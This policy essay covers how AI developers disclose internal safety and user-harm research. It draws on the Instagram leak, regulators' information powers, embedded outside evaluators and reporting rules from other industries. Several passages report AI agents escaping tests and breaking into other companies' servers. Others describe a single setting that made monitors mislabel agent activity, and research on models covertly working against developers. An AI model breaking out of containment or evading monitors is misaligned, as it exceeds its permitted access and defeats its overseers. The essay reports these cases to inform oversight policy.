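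Security matters most for findings like the biologist's. The FRONTIER Act would make the very largest developers publish outside assessments of how well they control catastrophic risk. Developers could remove material from the public version to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity, trade secrets and personal information, but they would have to describe and justify what they removed. They would also have to show federal officials the unredacted assessment on request. The sponsors evidently think that even a good reason to keep parts of these assessments from the public doesn't justify keeping them from the government.

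None of this justifies an agreement that forbids criticism, or a rule that staff must ask permission before they speak to a regulator. OpenAI says it never required such permission.

Employers can also point out that a sincere employee may have seen only part of the evidence or may misread it, as seems to have happened with the figure on suicidal thoughts in the letter to the SEC about Instagram. A regulator can demand the whole study and correct such a mistake before acting on it. A newspaper usually has to rely on what the employee brought or what the company chooses to release in reply.

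## Can regulators and outside evaluators see findings in time?

A regulator needs the study itself to correct an employee's misreading of it. Governments and outside evaluators have three ways to learn what a company knows. They can demand existing documents, test the product, or watch people work inside the company.

Testing the app would not have uncovered the Instagram research. An investigator posing as a 14-year-old could have recorded what the app recommended, but not what 50,590 users had told Facebook about comparing their looks with what they saw on Instagram. A demand for documents could have revealed the studies if it had covered them and Facebook had complied. An outsider working alongside Instagram's researchers would very probably have heard of the studies while they were under way, and might have noticed which proposals managers rejected.

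### Demands by American officials

The FTC can order companies to answer detailed written questions about their business without first suspecting them of breaking the law. In December 2020, nine months before the leak, it sent such orders to nine social media and video companies, including Facebook. It asked, among other things, how they researched user engagement and how their practices affected children and teenagers. By then Facebook had finished both of the 2019 studies it later published with notes. It is not publicly known whether Facebook gave them to the FTC. The FTC's staff published a report on the answers in September 2024, three years after the leak. The report dealt mainly with how the companies collected and used personal data.

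On 11 September 2025 the FTC used the same power on seven companies whose chatbots people may treat as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, approve characters, enforce age limits and use what people tell the chatbots. It also asked how they measure, test for and monitor harmful effects before and after release.

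That last question is probably the closest any American regulator has come to asking AI companies for internal studies like Instagram's. But a company could answer it by describing only its methods, unless the FTC also insisted on the results. More than a year later, the FTC does not appear to have published anything from the answers. If its report takes as long as the one on social media did, it will come out in June 2029. The law also stops the FTC from publishing confidential commercial information, so the report may not reveal which company found what. The FTC can still act on the answers, and it may know much more than the public does.

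In December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. They asked the companies to let independent auditors examine models before release and publish the results without the company's approval. The letter has no legal force, but attorneys general can usually follow one with a subpoena or a lawsuit. Ten states have since sued OpenAI.

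### The European Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

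The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it incomplete or misleading information. When senators asked Facebook about its own research, the company replied that it knew of no consensus on screen time. A reply like that to a formal request from the Commission would be much riskier.

The Commission has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that got out of tests and into other organisations' systems. It asked the companies how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported in October, citing Euronews. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Commission can't investigate the tests, because the AI Act exempts research and testing that a developer does before putting a model on the market. If they are right, the Commission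 could examine a chatbot on sale but not the internal test in which an agent broke into another company's servers.

Outside evaluators moved faster. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days inside OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August, more than three months before the news of the Commission's plans. But their access had serious gaps. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access data on the relevant infrastructure, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

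### What the evaluators agreed to

METR had no legal right of access to OpenAI. Outside evaluators work inside AI companies by invitation, and until recently the companies tightly controlled what evaluators could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts with outside testers. The testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and both the results from unreleased models and the contract terms were confidential. As recently as June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that its evaluation of a model called GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. OpenAI says it reviews such publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Those are good reasons for a review, but a communications team also protects the company's image.

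Testers also usually saw a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

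METR carried out the first of these in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw the exercise uncovered. Changing a single setting made the software mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR said the flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

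Anthropic made the arrangement more permanent in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announces employee-like access for a METR team and says METR will publish its own results. According to the news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can make them remove information in a few set categories, such as customer data, details of model design and confidential communications with lawyers. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

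Meta's lawyers suggested that researchers do their most sensitive work under attorney-client privilege. A developer that did the same could use the agreement's exception for lawyers to keep that work out of METR's reports, though METR could tell readers that it had removed something.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with its own subject. They publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The company had signalled the delays in September. One of the principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) is that a developer should have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it.

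| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Particular limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards; a study of monitoring may follow | No special limits announced |
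| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour; six weeks | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models | Training runs, to help find and fix faults | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns |

These terms let the assessors disclose what they could not do, whereas the older contracts barred them from revealing even the terms. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing and workspace. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete, unredacted findings, including those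 about internal models that the public won't see.

Conversations with staff are more restricted. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. That makes Apollo a poor choice for an employee who wants to report a troubling finding anonymously.

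In September Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz is right to welcome the programme and the choice of assessors, and right that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

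### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best test so far of what an outside reader can add came from a review with much weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers never intended. They worked only from the internal version of the company's August risk report.

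Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have removed the examples for security rather than to avoid embarrassment, since descriptions of monitoring failures might help someone evade the monitors. But the redactions made the company look better, and the public learned this only because someone independent had read both versions.

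Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers who see only the reviews a company allows can't tell whether it has blocked others. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. It was published on 20 October, about three months after the date it assessed.

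METR had far more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public saw much less of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely and could list or describe the important evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. That right was much broader than the set categories it had announced three weeks earlier, perhaps because METR began the work under older terms.

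Deeper access won't necessarily lead to fuller publication, because the evaluator sees more that the company has reason to protect. Anthropic's reason is stronger here than it would be for most safety findings. A detailed account of how a company speeds up AI research could help its rivals do the same, which many people who worry about AI don't want.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports that the redactions did not hide. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In the private version, the company's central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that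 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement fairly summarized Anthropic's best guess, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was.

An earlier review had also endorsed Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting its argument. In May, METR (2026) assessed the February risk report's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

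### How much of a review should the public see?

If METR had published only whether it agreed with Anthropic, readers would have learned that the risk was low but not about the weak survey or the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues describe four options for publishing the results of an embedded assessment. The table applies these options to an imaginary reviewer inside Facebook in early 2021.

| What the reviewer publishes | What the public would have learned |
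|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| A statement that the review took place | Someone independent had looked at Facebook's research on teenagers |
| A summary | A substantial minority of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies |
| A detailed report | The percentages, whom Facebook had asked and how, the lack of any test of cause, and what the company had done in response |

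Saying only that an inspection took place could be worse than saying nothing, because many people would find it reassuring. A summary would have told parents something useful, but outside scientists would have needed the detailed report to judge the research. The detailed report might also have prevented some of the confusion over the percentages.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could redact narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. The developer would then publish its plans for acting on the recommendations. On that schedule, the findings that Instagram's researchers presented in October 2019 could have been public by January 2020, about 20 months before the leak.

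In the same paper, Charnock and colleagues take developers' worries seriously. Evaluators may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work. They may also create evidence for someone else's lawsuit, as happened when a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a company that invites evaluators in takes risks that a more secretive rival avoids. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept the risk of embarrassment, because assessments are meant to find problems. To reduce the other risks, they suggest measures such as supervising evaluators, limiting what they take away and making them wait before joining a competitor.

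One suggestion is that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. This would do more harm than good, because a company could complete its favourable assessments and abandon the unfavourable ones, and outsiders could not tell an abandoned assessment from one that never began.

### Research on users is outside the scope

None of the announced agreements with evaluators specifically covers research on harm to users. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. METR's published reviews of Anthropic concern catastrophic risks. Transluce comes closest, because it will check whether OpenAI's tests catch manipulative behaviour, but it will be studying the model, so its results won't show how users are doing.

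An evaluator might still come across a survey of lonely teenagers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could omit material clearly outside the agreed scope, as long as this doesn't obscure a serious safety concern. A company and an evaluator could easily disagree about whether such a survey raised one.

There are sensible reasons to start elsewhere. Few organisations are qualified to do this work, and a model that breaks into other companies' computers is an urgent problem that outsiders can't study from a distance. OpenAI also has a council of wellbeing experts and a network of physicians to guide its mental health work. But advisers have a different job from evaluators, and OpenAI's description of them doesn't mention a right to inspect its research or publish their own findings.

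Anthropic doesn't publish everything because some information could be misused or would reveal commercially sensitive details of computing and training. Those reasons hardly apply to a survey of users. Privacy is a better objection, but an evaluator could check a finished study's questions, sample and results without reading any conversations. This check would take far less time and access than searching a training run for signs of deception.

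## What disclosure rule would avoid repeating the Facebook episode?

An outside evaluator can check a company's survey of its users only if the company grants access and discloses that the survey exists. By contrast, American law requires drug companies, chemical makers and manufacturers of household goods to report certain evidence of harm even if nobody asks for it. Pilots can also avoid punishment for their own mistakes by reporting them.

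### Rules from four other industries

| Field | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Starting a trial that the law covers, whatever the result | 21 days after the first patient joins; results usually within a year of the last main measurement | The public, on ClinicalTrials.gov | More than $10,000 a day |
| Chemicals | Information that "reasonably supports" a conclusion of substantial risk | 30 days | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes what isn't confidential | Nearly $50,000 a day, and possible prosecution |
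| Consumer products | A defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate if the company is unsure | The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which usually keeps it confidential | About $17 million for a related series of violations, and possible prosecution |
| Aviation | Anything unsafe that a pilot, controller or mechanic chooses to report | 10 days, to qualify for protection | NASA, which removes names before sharing it | None, because reporting is voluntary |

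A drug company has to register a trial before it knows the result, so it can't quietly drop the trials that go badly. Companies used to leave such trials unpublished often. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared the published trials of 12 antidepressants with the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) records of all 74 trials. Companies had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA judged favourable. Of the other 36, they had left 22 unpublished and written up 11 as if the drug had worked.

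Since 2007 the law has required companies and universities to post the results of trials as well as register them, but many have ignored it. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials and reported in 2020 that 41% had results posted on time and 64% had results posted at all. The FDA had not fined anyone. But the researchers could use the register to identify every trial with missing results, which nobody can do for research on chatbot users.

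Chemical makers have to report only when they find a possible risk, but they must do so early. Congress created this duty in 1976 because manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* gives the example of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers. EPA's *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003) tells companies not to wait for conclusive evidence and, where appropriate, to send preliminary results from unfinished studies. The more serious the effect, the less a company needs to know about how many people are exposed before it must report. It may not weigh a product's economic benefits against the risk when deciding whether to report.

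Some companies still found reasons not to report. In EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), the agency complained that they were "wrongly discounting" serious results by weighing them against other evidence. It wanted companies to send the result first and leave the full risk assessment to the agency. Under this rule, a company could attach its doubts to a study but couldn't use them to justify withholding it.

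According to EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*, the agency had received 25,222 initial notices under the chemical rule by December 2025, and many companies said they had responded to their findings by changing labels, warning workers or stopping production. But DuPont failed to report what it knew about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, from as early as 1981. EPA (2005) called the resulting $10.25 million settlement its largest civil administrative penalty ever, though it amounted to about 0.04% of DuPont's sales that year.

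The agency has also struggled to keep up with publishing and reviewing these reports. The Intercept (2021) found that EPA had received at least 1,240 of them since the start of 2019 but had posted only one on its public website. EPA (2022) blamed a lack of resources and began publishing again. EPA (2025) later announced that it had cleared a review backlog of more than 3,000 reports, 920 of which it had flagged as high interest.

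Product-safety reports are faster and more secret. The Consumer Product Safety Commission tells companies to report a hazard even if it has hurt nobody, and advises "when in doubt, report". But the law generally stops the commission from publishing a company's report unless the company agrees, the two sides settle, or the commission sues or makes a public health finding, so customers may keep using a product the commission already suspects is unsafe. Companies also report late. Peloton agreed in 2023 to pay $19 million, partly for waiting to report that its Tread+ treadmill could pull people underneath. By the time it reported, it knew of more than 150 incidents, including the death of a child.

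Aviation's system grew out of a warning that stayed inside one company. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington narrowly missed a mountain, and United alerted its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew on the same approach hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting confidential reports, but pilots had reason to distrust an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. It now receives roughly 100,000 a year. The FAA waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reports them within 10 days, but not for crimes, accidents or deliberate acts.

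Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, and collecting safety data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found that the FAA already had data showing 85 very close encounters there in just over three years.

### One finding under five rules

Suppose a chatbot developer recruits 12,000 volunteers for a four-month experiment that starts on 1 February. A random half can use the chatbot for as long as they like, and the rest are limited to an hour a day. On 1 June the researchers find no overall difference between the groups. But 400 of the volunteers had a manic or psychotic episode before the experiment. Among them, symptoms became seriously worse for 30 of the 200 with unlimited access (15%) and 16 of the 200 with the limit (8%).

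If the limit made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time. But the researchers compared ten groups, so the chance that at least one would show such a gap by luck is about one in four. The finding is preliminary but would matter a great deal if true. If 200,000 of the chatbot's users have a similar history and talk to it for hours a day, a gap of seven percentage points amounts to 14,000 people.

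Lawmakers could adapt the older rules for AI developers in at least five ways.

| Rule | Who learns something | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of user-harm studies begun | Anyone | The question, the sample and the planned comparisons, but not the result | By 22 February |
| Confidential report once a finding meets a threshold | A regulator | The gap among the 400 people, and the company's doubts about it | By 1 July |
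| Publication after six months | Anyone | The results for all ten groups, with their limits | By 1 December |
| Limited legal protection for reporting within 10 days | A regulator | The same as in the confidential report, but sooner | By 11 June |
| Minimum duty to study | The developer, and then whoever the other rules name | Whether long sessions harm vulnerable users, even if the developer would rather not have asked | Every year |

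The register would also help readers interpret the result. If the researchers had said in February that they planned to look at people with a history of mania or psychosis, the gap would be more convincing than if they had found it while searching through ten groups. It would be difficult to decide which of a developer's many small product experiments to include, but a regulator could name the subjects to include, such as suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence. Another part of chemical law provides a precedent. It requires companies to submit lists and copies of their health and safety studies on 50 specified substances, according to EPA.

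The confidential report needs a threshold, and the chemical rule offers a good one, which is evidence that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product can cause death or serious incapacity. The finding about the 400 people would probably meet it. Most of the Instagram research would not, because it concerned milder harm, so a developer under this rule alone could lawfully repeat most of what Facebook did.

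A regulator would also want to hear about individual cases of harm, which the company's own studies may not have covered. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models recommended a system for reporting harms that appear after an AI model's release, and thought existing regulators could act on some of what the system uncovered.

Publishing after a delay gives the developer time to repeat the study or add a safeguard. The limit in medicine is a year, but by then a developer may have replaced the model, so six months is a better limit for chatbots. The regulator should be able to shorten the delay if users are in danger, since 14,000 people could be getting worse during it.

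**Legal protection** must benefit the company without excusing the harm. EPA's 1991 programme is a useful model. Companies had complained that heavy fines discouraged them from searching their files for studies they should have reported, so EPA offered fixed penalties of $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, capped at $1 million per company. At first, participants had to agree that their late reports were violations. A later version, reproduced by EPA (2015), let them neither admit nor deny it. In the end, 123 companies took part.

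A settlement with Hewlett-Packard shows what the government gives up in return for disclosure. It capped the company's liability for an audit of its own compliance at $600,000, and the company then submitted nine reports of substantial risk. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* estimates that each report would otherwise have been a million-dollar case. The settlement seems worthwhile only if EPA would not have found the information in those reports on its own.

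Regulators still offer such deals. The law firm Keller and Heckman (2026) tells clients they can avoid up to 100% of the part of a fine that reflects how serious a chemical-law violation was. Arnold & Porter (2008), also a law firm, describes a programme in which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission protected companies from fines for late reports if they followed objective criteria for what to report. For AI developers, the protection should cover regulatory fines but not claims by injured users. A developer should lose it if it hides part of the finding or carries on as before.

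**A minimum duty to study** addresses a gap in the chemical reporting rule, which applies only to information a company already has. The Congressional Research Service's *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* explains that EPA can order a manufacturer to produce new information when it knows too little to judge a chemical's risks. An AI regulator would need to set some of the research questions itself so that a company couldn't leave out the awkward ones.

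### What to publish and what to send privately

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* weighs similar choices for the models that developers use in their own research. It sorts the information into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For each category, it compares the benefits of disclosure to outsiders with the risks.

If a developer discloses how far its internal model is ahead of its public one, outsiders can better judge how fast the risks are growing, but rivals also learn about its strategy, which may push them to go faster. Disclosing how long models work without human direction gives a sense of how bad an accident could be, though it may reveal valuable working methods. Evidence that staff have tested the company's monitoring by trying to defeat it is reassuring, but the details could help someone else defeat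 it. Rules on who may use a model show whether anyone is in charge, and may embarrass the company if they are weak.

The paper recommends nearly the same rule each time. Developers should publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted reviewers, with a new report every 90 days or whenever their use of the models changes significantly. The paper concludes that this would address most of the risks. That is plausible, but it did not measure the costs to developers, and it acknowledges that outsiders can't easily verify such reports without access to the models.

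Three of the categories carry over well to research on users. Along with the result, the developer in the example could publish how many people use the chatbot for more than an hour a day (usage), whether it has added a time limit (mitigations), and who made that decision and why (governance). Readers could then judge whether the company had acted on its research. They still can't do this for most of the proposals Facebook rejected.

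### Four objections

| Rule | Does it deter research? | Does it expose private data? | Does it help attackers? | Does it flood regulators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Somewhat, since each entry invites questions | No | Not if entries for weapons tests stay general | No, since nobody has to review every entry |
| Confidential report | Somewhat, since it may lead to an investigation | Very little, if it contains only totals | Only if the regulator's files leak | It could, if the threshold is low or staff are few |
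| Delayed publication | Yes, more than the others | It could, in very small groups | Rarely, for studies of users | No |
| Legal protection | No, it reduces the fear of fines | No | No | It adds some reports |
| Minimum duty to study | It sets a floor, but may replace better research | It requires more sensitive data | No | It adds study plans to check |

Whether reports would flood the regulator depends mostly on staffing. EPA estimates that each chemical report takes the company about 50 hours to prepare and the agency about seven to handle. Suppose 20 AI developers each ran 100 registered studies a year and 5% of the studies met the threshold for a confidential report. The regulator would get 100 reports a year, and handling them at seven hours each would take less than half of one person's working year. Even at 70 hours each, four people could handle them. Reports pile up without enough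 staff, as EPA's backlog shows, so the law should fund the posts, perhaps through a fee on developers.

Attackers would learn little from most research on users. An exception is a study that finds which phrases make lonely people most dependent on a chatbot, because a fraudster could use those phrases. The developer could publish the size of the effect and give the wording only to the regulator. Safety evaluations of weapons or hacking need more secrecy, so the six-month rule shouldn't require developers to publish the details of those evaluations.

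When publishing findings, the developer can protect privacy by reporting totals, merging groups of fewer than ten people and leaving out all conversations. The minimum duty to study raises a harder privacy problem, because the developer must know which users have a history of psychosis to find out whether they get worse. The duty would create a new store of very sensitive records at companies that already hold a great deal of such data. An independent university team could keep the medical histories and give the developer only the results, but the team would still have to store those records.

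No disclosure rule fully answers the objection that disclosure deters research. Drug companies accept trial registration because they can't sell a new drug without running trials, but a developer can sell a chatbot without studying its users. The paper on internal deployments warns that pressure to publish could likewise discourage developers from examining their own governance practices too closely. It suggests confidential reviews as one remedy. These would reduce the fear of bad publicity, but not of regulators or lawsuits.

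The minimum duty limits the damage, because a developer that abandoned all its voluntary research would still have to do the required study. But a regulator writing standard questions will be slower and less imaginative than researchers who see the product every day. A developer might do the required study well and stop its voluntary research, and the public could lose the kind of work that first identified the problem.

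### The rules applied to Facebook

A register combined with publication after six months is probably the best protection against another Facebook episode. Instagram's researchers circulated "Hard Life Moments" in November 2019. Under these two rules, the public would have known about the survey before the results came in, and Facebook would have had to publish them by May 2020, 16 months before the leak. When members of Congress asked Zuckerberg about children's mental health in 2021, they could have quoted the findings to him.

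The confidential report would have added less. The strongest candidate for reporting among the October 2019 findings is that 16 of about 2,500 people said they had suicidal thoughts that began on Instagram. The harm is serious enough to report, but Facebook could have argued that a few people's own accounts of the cause don't reasonably support a conclusion about the app. A regulator that adopted CPSC's advice would still want the report.

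Facebook might still have tried to avoid the rules by calling its surveys product tests or by never asking about suicide. This would be harder if a regulator chose the topics and wrote some of the questions, and a former employee or a lawsuit might later expose an unregistered study. The penalty would then have to be large enough to deter companies. Elliot Kaye, a former CPSC chairman, recalls that Congress raised the commission's fines so that companies wouldn't dismiss them as a cost of doing business. A company of Facebook's size could easily dismiss even the $17 million maximum for a series of product-safety violations. It would be better to set the fine as a percentage of revenue, as in the EU's AI Act.
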